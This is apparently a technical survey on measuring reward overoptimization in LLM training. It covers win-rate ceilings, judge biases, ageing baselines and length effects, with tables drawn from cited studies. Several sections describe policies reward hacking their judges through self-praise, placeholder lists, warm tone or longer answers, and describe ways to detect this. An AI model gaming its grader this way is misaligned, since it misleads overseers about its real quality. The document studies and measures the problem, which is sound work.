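The table shows how the win rate changes when quality falls by 0.5 from four starting points, with 805 prompts and independent samples before and after. The last column is the fall in win rate divided by its standard error. A fall with a ratio below about 2 is hard to tell from chance.

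| Fall in q | Win rate before (%) | Win rate after (%) | Fall (points) | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0 | 62.2 | 50.0 | 12.2 | 5.0 |
| 2.0 to 1.5 | 88.1 | 81.8 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 3.0 to 2.5 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 4.0 to 3.5 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The policy loses the same amount of quality in every row. The loss is obvious in the first row, but in the last a researcher would probably report a plateau. Random error also shrinks as win rates near 100%, but more slowly than the drop in win rate does, so detecting the fall from 95.3% as clearly as the fall from 62.2% would take more than four times as many prompts, or roughly 3,500.

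Two checkpoints normally answer the same prompts, so their results aren't independent. Comparing them prompt by prompt removes some noise and improves these odds a little.

The ceiling can also make a run look overoptimized when it isn't. If the win rate levels off at 97% while the proxy reward keeps climbing, the plot looks like the start of Gao's hump, even if quality is rising as fast as before. A flat curve near 100% can therefore mean that quality is rising, steady or slowly falling.

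### What else bends the curve

If every prompt has the same q, as we have assumed so far, the ceiling can make a decline in quality look smaller but can't make it look like a rise. Real test sets mix easy and hard prompts, though, and the win rate is an average over them. Suppose the policy leads by q = 6 on half the prompts, where it wins 99.8% of the time, and is level with the baseline on the other half. Its overall win rate is about 75%, which seems far from the ceiling. Now suppose optimization lowers q by 2 on the prompts where the policy leads and raises it by 0.5 on the rest. Average quality falls by 0.75, but the win rate rises by about 5 points, because the damaged answers still beat the baseline 98% of the time. An overoptimized policy could plausibly get worse on prompts it used to answer very well while picking up narrow wins elsewhere.

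Ties reduce the range further. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts from Chatbot Arena, lets the judge declare a tie, which counts as half a win. The frequency of ties depends heavily on the judge's instructions. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 declared ties in 18.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons when it reasoned before the verdict and in 43.5% when it gave only a verdict. The average score changed much less, from about 53.5 to 49.4, so readers can't tell from the score alone how many comparisons were tied. If 43.5% of prompts stayed tied however much the policy improved, its score could never exceed about 78%. A large improvement would break many of those ties, though some questions have short, simple answers that no policy can improve on.

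Judges that score one answer at a time can reach the top of their scale even sooner. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded ten models on MT-Bench's 1-to-10 scale and gave an average score of 9.58. With whole-number scores, most answers must have received a 9 or a 10, and an answer that is better than one scored 10 can't score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same models an average of 7.64, so how close scores are to the maximum depends on the judge as well as the answers.

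Random errors by the judge would lower the ceiling too. If a judge picked the wrong answer in 3% of all comparisons, even a perfect policy would win only 97%. But judges seem to be inconsistent mostly on a limited set of comparisons. When Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on the same Arena-Hard comparisons, 87.5% of the verdicts never changed. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. This inconsistency probably adds noise to close comparisons more than it limits the maximum win rate.

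This affects curve fitting because Gao's formula has no upper or lower limit and a win rate has both. If we treat the gain in the earlier example (α = 1, β = 0.4) as a gain in q, quality peaks at d ≈ 4.5 and has fallen by about 0.45 at d = 8. A policy that starts level with the baseline peaks at a win rate of 85.7% and drops to 79.3%. A policy that starts with a lead of 2 peaks at 97.8% and drops to 96.6%. Both peak at the same d, but a researcher who fits the formula directly to win rates will find a much gentler decline in the second. They may conclude that the second policy resists overoptimization better, when the only difference is a weaker baseline. The formula also fails at low win rates, because it predicts an unlimited fall and a win rate can't go below zero.

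### How small a difference can a win rate detect?

Even in the middle of the scale, win rates are less precise than many published comparisons require. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) compared 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, using four judges and both answer orders, and estimated the smallest detectable difference in win rate. For one judge, this was 10.1 points with 500 prompts and 9.8 with 805. Anand also collected 53 win-rate improvements from published papers. The median was 7 points, and 37 of the 53 were below the detectable size.

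Adding prompts hardly reduces this error, because most of it comes from judges disagreeing about particular systems. Anand's variance estimates imply that even with unlimited prompts, the smallest detectable difference would be about 9 points for a claim that another judge would be expected to confirm. If the judge is gold by definition, disagreement with other judges no longer counts as error, and the smallest detectable difference at 805 prompts is a little over 3 points. A win-rate curve can therefore be precise enough to study one judge's preferences but too noisy to support claims about general quality. These figures are rough, since the complete data covered only 11 systems and fewer than 24 prompts, and Anand's baseline and judges differ from those in the published papers.

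Answer order also affects win rates. In Anand's experiment, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first, and for one system the gap was 25 points. Rafailov and colleagues shuffled the order, which prevents a consistent advantage but leaves some noise. Judging each pair in both orders removes more of that noise but takes twice as many judgments.

Ayyagari tested whether neighbouring models on a leaderboard could be told apart. Among ten models judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were too close to separate, as were four of the nine on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. With the judge fixed, most of the uncertainty came from the limited set of prompts. Accounting for the judge's own inconsistency made at most one more pair too close to separate. Neighbouring checkpoints of a single policy may be closer still, so a small dip between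 two of them is weak evidence of overoptimization, and a steady decline over several checkpoints is much better evidence.

### Ageing baselines

Win rates approach 100% faster when the baseline is old. AlpacaEval 2, a later benchmark from the same line of work as AlpacaFarm, uses a GPT-4 model from November 2023 as its baseline, and the first version of Arena-Hard uses one from March 2023. Ayyagari's 2026 study still had to compare Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with these older models' answers, because the baseline is part of each benchmark's definition.

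Some recent models still score well below 100% on AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari measured win rates of 39.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 39.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Stronger models score closer to 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite reached length-adjusted win rates of 86.3% and 85.4%, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

A policy can also beat the baseline without becoming more capable. In *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) took the GPT-4 model that AlpacaEval 2 uses as its baseline and prompted it to give fuller and better-reasoned answers. Its win rate rose to 70.2%, from the 50% that the baseline scores against itself by definition. Part of this gain comes from longer answers, but it shows that a policy can cover about 20 of the 50 points between parity and a 100% win rate by changing its style.

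Older benchmarks also track human preferences less closely than they once did. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's human rankings and found lower correlations than their creators had reported at release. AlpacaEval's correlation had fallen to 0.76, one of the largest drops. Saturation could explain some of this, as could developers tuning their models to the benchmark.

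Many training experiments make the problem worse by using the starting policy as the baseline. The win rate then starts at 50%, and training pushes it toward 100%, leaving less room to measure further gains. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates measured this way for small models trained with an online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy. With a deliberately weak reward model as the judge, win rates often passed 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. That judge also guided the training, so its win rate was a proxy reward and overoptimization would be expected. With a stronger reward model, one of the policies won only 50 to 60% of comparisons. A win rate above 90% may therefore reflect a weak judge more than a good policy.

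### Remedies and their limits

A simple correction is to convert the win rate to log-odds, log(w/(1 − w)), which recovers q if every prompt has the same q. For example, Hu and colleagues' prompt raised GPT-3.5's win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.5% to 29.9%, a gain of 14 points, and GPT-4's by 20 points. Both gains are about 0.85 in log-odds, so the prompt seems to help the two models equally, and GPT-3.5's gain looks smaller in percentage points only because it starts nearer the bottom of the scale.

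Converting win rates to log-odds can't recover information that is missing from the comparisons. With 805 prompts, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.07 at a win rate of 50%, 0.16 at 95% and 0.35 at 99%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite. The conversion makes a decline look larger, but its error bars grow too, so a fall of 2.4 standard errors stays at about 2.4. Averaging over unequal prompts can also make the log-odds understate a decline. In the earlier example with half the prompts already won, a fall of 0.5 in quality on every prompt lowers the log-odds of the overall win rate by only 0.31.

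A stronger baseline moves the policy's win rate back towards 50%, where comparisons carry more information. The second version of Arena-Hard adopted one, and also introduced 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. Its baseline for the hard prompts is o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025. Scores were soon high again, as Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, released less than three months after o3-mini, scores 86.8 on the hard prompts and 92.4 on creative writing. An 8-billion-parameter policy that had learned to write for its judge scored 90.8 on creative writing, with a margin of error that overlaps o3's.

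If the baseline is too strong, the policy's win rate stays near 0% instead. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports Arena-Hard v2 scores between 0.6 and 12.0 for a base model and eleven versions trained from it in different ways. The slope w(1 − w) is as small at 3% as at 97%, so most of these scores are weak evidence of which version is better. The same models' scores were more spread out on WildBench, another judged benchmark, ranging from −63.1 to −3.7. Overoptimization experiments usually train small policies to save money, so a baseline chosen for the best current models would be a poor fit for them.

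Changing the baseline also breaks comparisons with earlier results, and scores can shift even with the same baseline. *RLBFF* (2025) describes rerunning Arena-Hard v2's scoring script on existing answers. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 58.0 on the official leaderboard to 50.1, and QwQ-32B fell from 43.5 to 35.6, but the gap between them stayed at 14.5 points. Comparing scores from the same run seems much safer than comparing a new score with a published one.

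Researchers can avoid an outside baseline by comparing checkpoints with each other. Suppose a policy falls from q = 3 to q = 2.5. Its win rate against the old baseline drops from 95.3% to 92.4%, or 2.4 standard errors. If the judge compares the two checkpoints directly, the earlier one should win about 62% of comparisons, which is about 7 standard errors from an even split. The direct comparison also takes half as many verdicts, because the judge makes one comparison per prompt instead of two. To test for a suspected hump, researchers can compare the checkpoint at the apparent peak with the later ones.

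Ranking checkpoints by head-to-head comparison relies on the judge's preferences being consistent across pairs. A judge may prefer checkpoint B to A and C to B, but A to C, in which case no single quality score describes all three. Comparing every pair would reveal this, but ten checkpoints make 45 pairs. Neighbouring checkpoints also often give similar answers, so ties and answer order have more influence on the results. Head-to-head results show only relative quality, so a researcher still needs an outside baseline to know whether the policy is good.

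Harder prompts help only if they separate the policy from the baseline, because two bad answers to an impossible question can easily tie. Anand kept prompts on which a separate judge gave different systems clearly different scores, instead of selecting for difficulty alone. Differences between systems then accounted for 16.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 4.1 to 4.5% for MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and 19.2% for Arena-Hard, which didn't use this selection. Deciding which systems to use for the selection is hard in an overoptimization study, because prompts that separate weak models from strong ones may not separate a policy at its peak from the same policy after it has begun to decline. Choosing prompts where those two checkpoints differ and then reporting results on the same prompts would exaggerate the decline, so the final comparison needs new prompts.

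## When does a judge's bias hide overoptimization, and when does it exaggerate it?

A gold judge can distort an overoptimization curve even when the win rate is far from its ceiling and the test set is large. Judges give higher scores for traits unrelated to quality, such as length or confident wording. The distortion depends less on the strength of this bias than on whether training changes how often the policy's answers have these traits.

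### Quality plus bias

Suppose the average gold score at checkpoint t is G(t) = Q(t) + b(t). Here Q is the true quality of the policy's answers, and b is the average amount by which the judge overrates them (negative if it underrates them). Between any two checkpoints, the changes add up in the same way:

ΔG = ΔQ + Δb

The measured trend is the true trend plus the trend in the bias. A judge that overrates every answer by three points raises the whole curve by three points but doesn't change its shape or where it peaks.

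The bias can change even if the judge's weights and prompt stay the same. Suppose the judge adds a bonus c to any answer with a bulleted list, and a share f(t) of the policy's answers have one. Then b(t) = c × f(t). The preference c is fixed, but b grows if training makes lists more common. If lists have no effect on quality, there are four cases:

| | Training makes the feature more common | Training makes it less common |
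|---|---|---|
| Judge likes the feature | Measured trend too high; can hide a decline | Measured trend too low; can invent a decline |
| Judge dislikes the feature | Measured trend too low; can invent a decline | Measured trend too high; can hide a decline |

If the proxy and the gold judge are both biased toward a feature, we should expect the gold score to hide a decline in quality, because training increases whatever the proxy rewards. The gap between the two scores doesn't reveal the decline either, since the shared bonus raises both and cancels when we subtract one from the other.

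A judge's bias also hides overoptimization when the training reward wrongly penalizes the same feature. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) describes a rule-based answer checker that marked "62°" wrong when the reference answer was "62". The checker supplied both the training rewards and the evaluation scores, so a policy could have raised both by dropping the degree sign, without getting better at geometry. The effect would have been small, because fixing the fault changed only 237 of 57,600 verdicts.

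The next table works through a hidden decline and an invented one over four checkpoints.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden decline:** true quality | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judge's bonus | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Measured score | 0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| **Invented decline:** true quality | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge's penalty | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
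| Measured score | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the hidden decline, the policy is back to its starting quality at checkpoint 4, where its measured score is highest. The hump disappears because the bonus grows by 0.6 per checkpoint while quality falls by 0.5. If the bonus grew by only 0.4, the measured scores would be 0, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2. The hump would still be visible, but the measured score would fall by only 0.2 from its peak, while quality falls by 1.

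In the invented decline, quality reaches a plateau and stays there, but the measured curve looks like a textbook case of overoptimization.

A bonus for having a feature stops growing once every answer has it. If that happens at checkpoint 4 in the hidden-decline example, and quality then falls by another 0.5, the measured score drops from 1.8 to 1.3. Longer training can therefore expose a decline that the bias had hidden. This may take much longer with a bias toward long answers, because answers can keep growing until they reach the policy's length limit.

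### A good fit doesn't rule out bias

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), can fit a biased judge's scores perfectly. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence. If the judge's bias b grows in proportion to d, so that b = kd, the measured score is d((α + k) − β log d), which is the same formula with a different α.

In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, a bias of k = 0.2 moves the measured peak from about 20 nats to about 55. A developer who stopped there would measure a gain of 3.0 but have a true gain of only 1.5, compared with 1.8 at the true peak. With k = −0.2, the measured peak is at about 7 nats, where the true gain is 1.6.

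This kind of bias leaves β unchanged, so comparing proxies by β would still be valid if the bias grew at the same rate for each. But the recommended stopping point would be wrong for every proxy.

### Judges that pass or fail each answer

For a judge that only accepts or rejects answers, error rates describe bias more naturally than an added bonus does. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If 60% of the policy's answers are good, the judge accepts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. If the share of good answers falls to 50%, the judge accepts 55%. The acceptance rate falls by only 7 points when the share of good answers falls by 10, because the difference between the two acceptance rates, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, multiplies every change in that share.

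*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) proves the general result for comparisons between two versions of a system. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by a constant, and its sign is right as long as the judge does better than chance. If the error rates differ between versions, the measured difference can shift or reverse sign.

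Training could cause such a reversal by teaching the policy to write bad answers that look good. If the judge in our example accepted 40% of the later policy's bad answers instead of 20%, it would accept 65% of that policy's answers overall. The 10-point decline would then look like a 3-point improvement.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) calls this problem version-dependent judge error, because an unchanged judge has to assess different outputs from each new version of a system. It compares the problem to one in medical statistics, where a diagnostic test's error rates in one group of patients may not hold in another.

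### Can a fixed bias create a hump?

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed bias can't explain the falling gold scores in their experiments. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on medical and scientific prompts. Each prompt had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that GPT-4o mini marked as met. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from other datasets.

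On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

Yang and colleagues read this divergence as reward hacking. They argue that a judge with a fixed bias shifts its curve by a constant, so it can neither create nor remove a divergence between the two curves. This holds if "fixed bias" means that the judge overrates the answers by the same average amount at every checkpoint, but not if it means that the judge has a fixed preference, which is enough to produce both distortions in the four-checkpoint table.

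They concede most of this, listing among the paper's limitations that the divergence can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy. This matters because the answers changed a great deal. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on the science prompts every answer ran up to the length limit. A gold judge with a slight bias against any of these features would have given lower scores even if the content had stayed the same.

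The decline is probably still real. Answers full of placeholder lists are worse by most people's standards, and other judges' scores have declined in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also trained a policy on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. The policy's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also gave its best scores in the middle of training. A quirk of Claude Sonnet 4.6 is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, though all these judges might share a bias.

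Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how the training judge's errors changed. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria the judge newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini on medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. So a weak judge's bias can grow a lot as a policy trains against it, while a stronger judge's may stay fairly steady. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a strong judge and the policy never trained against it, so its bias probably changed less than GPT-4o mini's.

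*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no criterion earns a reward every time. At a dropout rate of about 50%, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench-Hard and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. Peak scores barely changed on HealthBench-Hard and rose by about two points on ResearchQA, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline. Nearly every setting had only one training run. The comparisons also depend on the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may favor the more varied text that policies trained with dropout write, even when it is no better.

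### When the rubric is the shared bias

A stronger gold judge doesn't help if the bias is in the instructions that both judges follow. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy they had trained with gpt-oss-120b, whose scores had stayed close to the panel's throughout. They asked the three panel models to compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't.

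The rubrics seem to cause much of this difference. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to checks for errors or unwanted content. Training made the answers 2.8 times as long. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without a rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. The training judge's rubric scores and the panel's both rose, so comparing them would not have revealed this overall decline.

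The judges without a rubric could also be wrong. Their instructions were to score conciseness as one of five qualities and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This may have made them too harsh on long answers and so exaggerated the decline. The results show that at least one set of instructions is misleading, and human ratings of the same answers would help to show which. The drop in factual correctness is the best reason to trust the judges without a rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the number of incorrect claims rose during training.

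### Adding a known bias to a judge

In ordinary experiments, nobody knows the true size of b. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a bias of known size. Its setup, CHERRL, models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. One judge gives each answer a clean score from 0 to 1 against a rubric. A second judge checks for a chosen feature, and the reward is the clean score plus 0.5 if the feature is present. The reward stands in for a biased judge's score, and the clean score is what that judge would give without the added bias.

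One study tested four judge biases, which favoured particular words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. It trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical advice, for eight runs in total. In six runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. Using the biased score as the gold reward would have hidden the decline or plateau in all six.

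The table gives the step at which exploitation began, which Wang and colleagues defined as the point where the gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature had both passed set thresholds. The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, is above 1 if the feature appeared more often in good answers and below 1 if it appeared more often in bad ones.

| Dataset | Added bias | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
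|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner when the favored feature tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on real quality also makes such a feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. When a feature appears mostly in bad answers, their poor quality lowers the reward, so the policy explores the feature less. If this is right, the biases a policy finds first are also the hardest to notice, because early in training the favored features become more common as the answers really improve.

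The evidence for this explanation is limited. A follow-up repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. One run had a bias toward particular words on HealthBench, and the other had a bias toward the three-part format on VerInstruct. At both bonus sizes, the policy found the word bias much sooner, even though it had the lower odds ratio. The different datasets may explain the reversal, but the odds ratio clearly isn't the only influence. Rarity probably matters too, because the two runs without exploitation had biases toward a warm tone on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, and both features are uncommon in those settings.

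How hard a favored feature is to produce also affects how fast it spreads once the policy has found it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. During training, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. In the other five runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start of exploitation. A gold judge's bias toward a feature that is easy to produce could therefore bend its reward curve suddenly.

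### The self-praise run

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained policies on outside benchmarks. IFBench uses a program to check whether an answer follows precise instructions, while Arena-Hard uses a language model judge.

| Policy | IFBench (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained on VerInstruct with no added bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with the word bias | 27.3 | 9.5 |
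| Trained with the format bias | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Trained with the self-praise bias | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The self-praise policy lost 8 points on IFBench, about a quarter of the original model's score, but its Arena-Hard score did not fall. It also scored two points higher on Arena-Hard than the policy trained with no added bias, even though that policy scored almost 10 points higher on IFBench. A researcher using Arena-Hard as the gold reward would have missed the self-praise policy's decline and might have reported a decline in the other policy.

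Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy. This is plausible, but a policy could also get worse at following precise instructions without getting worse at Arena-Hard's tasks, which test different skills. A two-point gap could also be chance, since with 500 prompts a score near 10% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

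Other results suggest that judge scores don't always hide this kind of decline. The same self-praise policy fell from 4.5 to 3.9 on WritingBench, a writing benchmark that also relies on a judge. The self-praise policy trained on HealthBench also declined, falling from 10.3 to 8.5 on Arena-Hard. One could test the explanation by deleting the self-praise from the answers and having the Arena-Hard judge grade them again. If the score dropped, that would mean the self-praise had been raising it.

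CHERRL's clean score also has limits, because "clean" means only that the researchers added no bonus. The judge may have its own biases, and it comes from the same broad model family as the policy. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 evaluation steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095. That average doesn't distinguish between cases where the judge scored higher and cases where it scored lower, so it can't show whether the judge's scores rose relative to the researchers' as training went on.

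### Which error is more likely?

Good evidence of a judge's bias producing a false decline in quality is harder to find, but judges do penalize harmless features. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. Human judges still graded the answers on correctness, but the phrases affected the judgments of all five language models tested.

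Of the paper's 1,000 GPT-4 answers, 844 were correct. Llama 3 8B would accept about 88% of the 1,000 as written, but only about 42% with phrases expressing uncertainty added. A policy that learned to express uncertainty would therefore seem to lose about half its accuracy while giving the same answers. For Llama 3 70B, the drop is from about 85% to 81%. Current judges may be less sensitive than these old models, but even a four-point drop could look like mild overoptimization.

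Rubric judges seem to err mostly by accepting too much, which is also the conclusion of *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders. Yang and colleagues compared the two judges' verdicts at step 600 of the runs without dropout. GPT-4o mini accepted what Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected on more than 40% of all criteria, and the reverse happened on at most 3.1%. If gold judges make similar errors and policies learn to exploit them, hidden declines should be more common than invented ones. A judge's bias against length or hedging could still reverse this in a particular experiment.

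### Measuring how the bias changes

Researchers can look for a changing bias by tracking which features become more common during training. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that does this by comparing answers from different checkpoints, without access to the clean scores. It detected exploitation in all six runs where it occurred and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined sampled checkpoints one at a time missed three of the six. The main comparison left out the two runs without exploitation, so it doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

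A feature can be common without the judge rewarding it. Removing the feature from a sample of answers and grading them again directly estimates its effect on the score, as long as the edit changes nothing else. This works well for a closing sentence of self-praise but much less well for length, because shortening an answer usually removes content.

Researchers can use human labels to measure the total bias without guessing its source, but they need labels from several checkpoints. A correction based on only one can increase the bias. In the pass/fail example, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 65% while the true share of good answers fell from 60% to 50%. Correcting both acceptance rates with the judge's original error rates gives 60% and 64%, so the false gain grows from 3 points to more than 4. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* cites a proof that applying the same correction to every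 checkpoint enlarges this kind of bias in general, and an experiment in which doing so led to confident conclusions with the wrong sign.

A few hundred human labels are enough to detect a large change in the judge's bias. Suppose a pass/fail judge disagrees with people on a quarter of answers, and people label 200 answers at each of two checkpoints. The estimated change in bias then has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a change of 10 points or more. Many of the declines researchers report are smaller than that.

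## How much of a judged gain is length or formatting?

Length is the easiest judge bias to study, because preference training usually makes answers longer and length is easy to measure. It accounts for a large part of many judged gains, including between a third and a half of the gain in one comparison. It's harder to tell how much of that part is bias, because longer answers often contain more useful information. Lists, bold text and other formatting also raise judge scores, and correcting for length doesn't remove their effect.

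### Training on length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much PPO achieves beyond making answers longer. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions with labels based on upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made labels). They then repeated the training, replacing the learned reward model with a formula that gives the highest score to answers of a chosen length and lower scores the further an answer is from that length. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's on 500 prompts. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

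| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Standard PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO rewarded only for length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same, with no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting policy | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the small differences between the two could be due to chance.

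This doesn't show that the annotators simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than the length-trained policy did, but either barely changed the win rate or lowered it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive padding would move the policy far from its starting point, so the penalty may make it add description instead. If so, training on length alone improved the answers somewhat, and the learned reward models contributed little beyond that.

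"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of PPO's reward gain remained at equal length by grouping answers into 20-token bands and comparing rewards within each band. Better scores at the same length accounted for only 2% of the gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so lengthening them could add less reward. These shares describe the proxy reward, so they don't measure how much of the judged win rate came from length.

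Another of their runs shows that a judged gain doesn't require longer answers. They balanced the Stack preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then retrained the reward model. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting policy's, and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO.

### Length and the early peak in DPO

DPO lengthens answers too. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. In both datasets, the preferred answers were on average only about three or four tokens longer than the rejected ones, but the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

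To control this, they added a length term to DPO's loss, which becomes −log σ(m + α(L₁ − L₂)). Here m is the usual margin between the preferred and rejected answers, L₁ and L₂ are their lengths, and α sets the strength of the correction. The extra term lowers the loss when the preferred answer is longer, so that pair changes the model less, and it has the opposite effect when the preferred answer is shorter.

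GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the preferred answers in the dataset. The length term made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. Some policies trained with the length term wrote answers about as long as those from standard DPO with a tight KL budget, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. However, these policies had also moved further from the starting model, so the comparison changes the KL budget as well as the loss. A policy can therefore improve a lot without lengthening its answers, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of standard DPO's gain came from length.

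Park and colleagues also followed two dialogue runs for two epochs, one with standard DPO and one with an added length term. In the standard run, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, when the win rate also peaked. Length and KL divergence kept rising afterwards, with no further gain in win rate. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily and ended higher, with answers about half as long as in the standard run. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO quickly exploits GPT-4's preference for length and then fails to learn subtler features. The early peak in a raw win-rate curve may therefore partly reflect how fast the answers grew. The later plateau could hide a decline in quality, since the answers were still getting longer.

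### Removing length from a win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct the judge's verdicts after the fact. They estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For each model, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(a + φ tanh(ΔL/s) + cγ)

The first term, a, is the model's general lead over the baseline. In the second term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the estimated effect of length. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. In the third term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction, which they estimate from all the models on the leaderboard, and c is the difference between how that difficulty affects this model and how it affects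 the baseline. They then set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons, which is 0.85 in log-odds, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If the length coefficient φ is 1, length contributes tanh(1), or about 0.76, of that 0.85. Removing it leaves 0.09, which corresponds to a win rate of about 52%.

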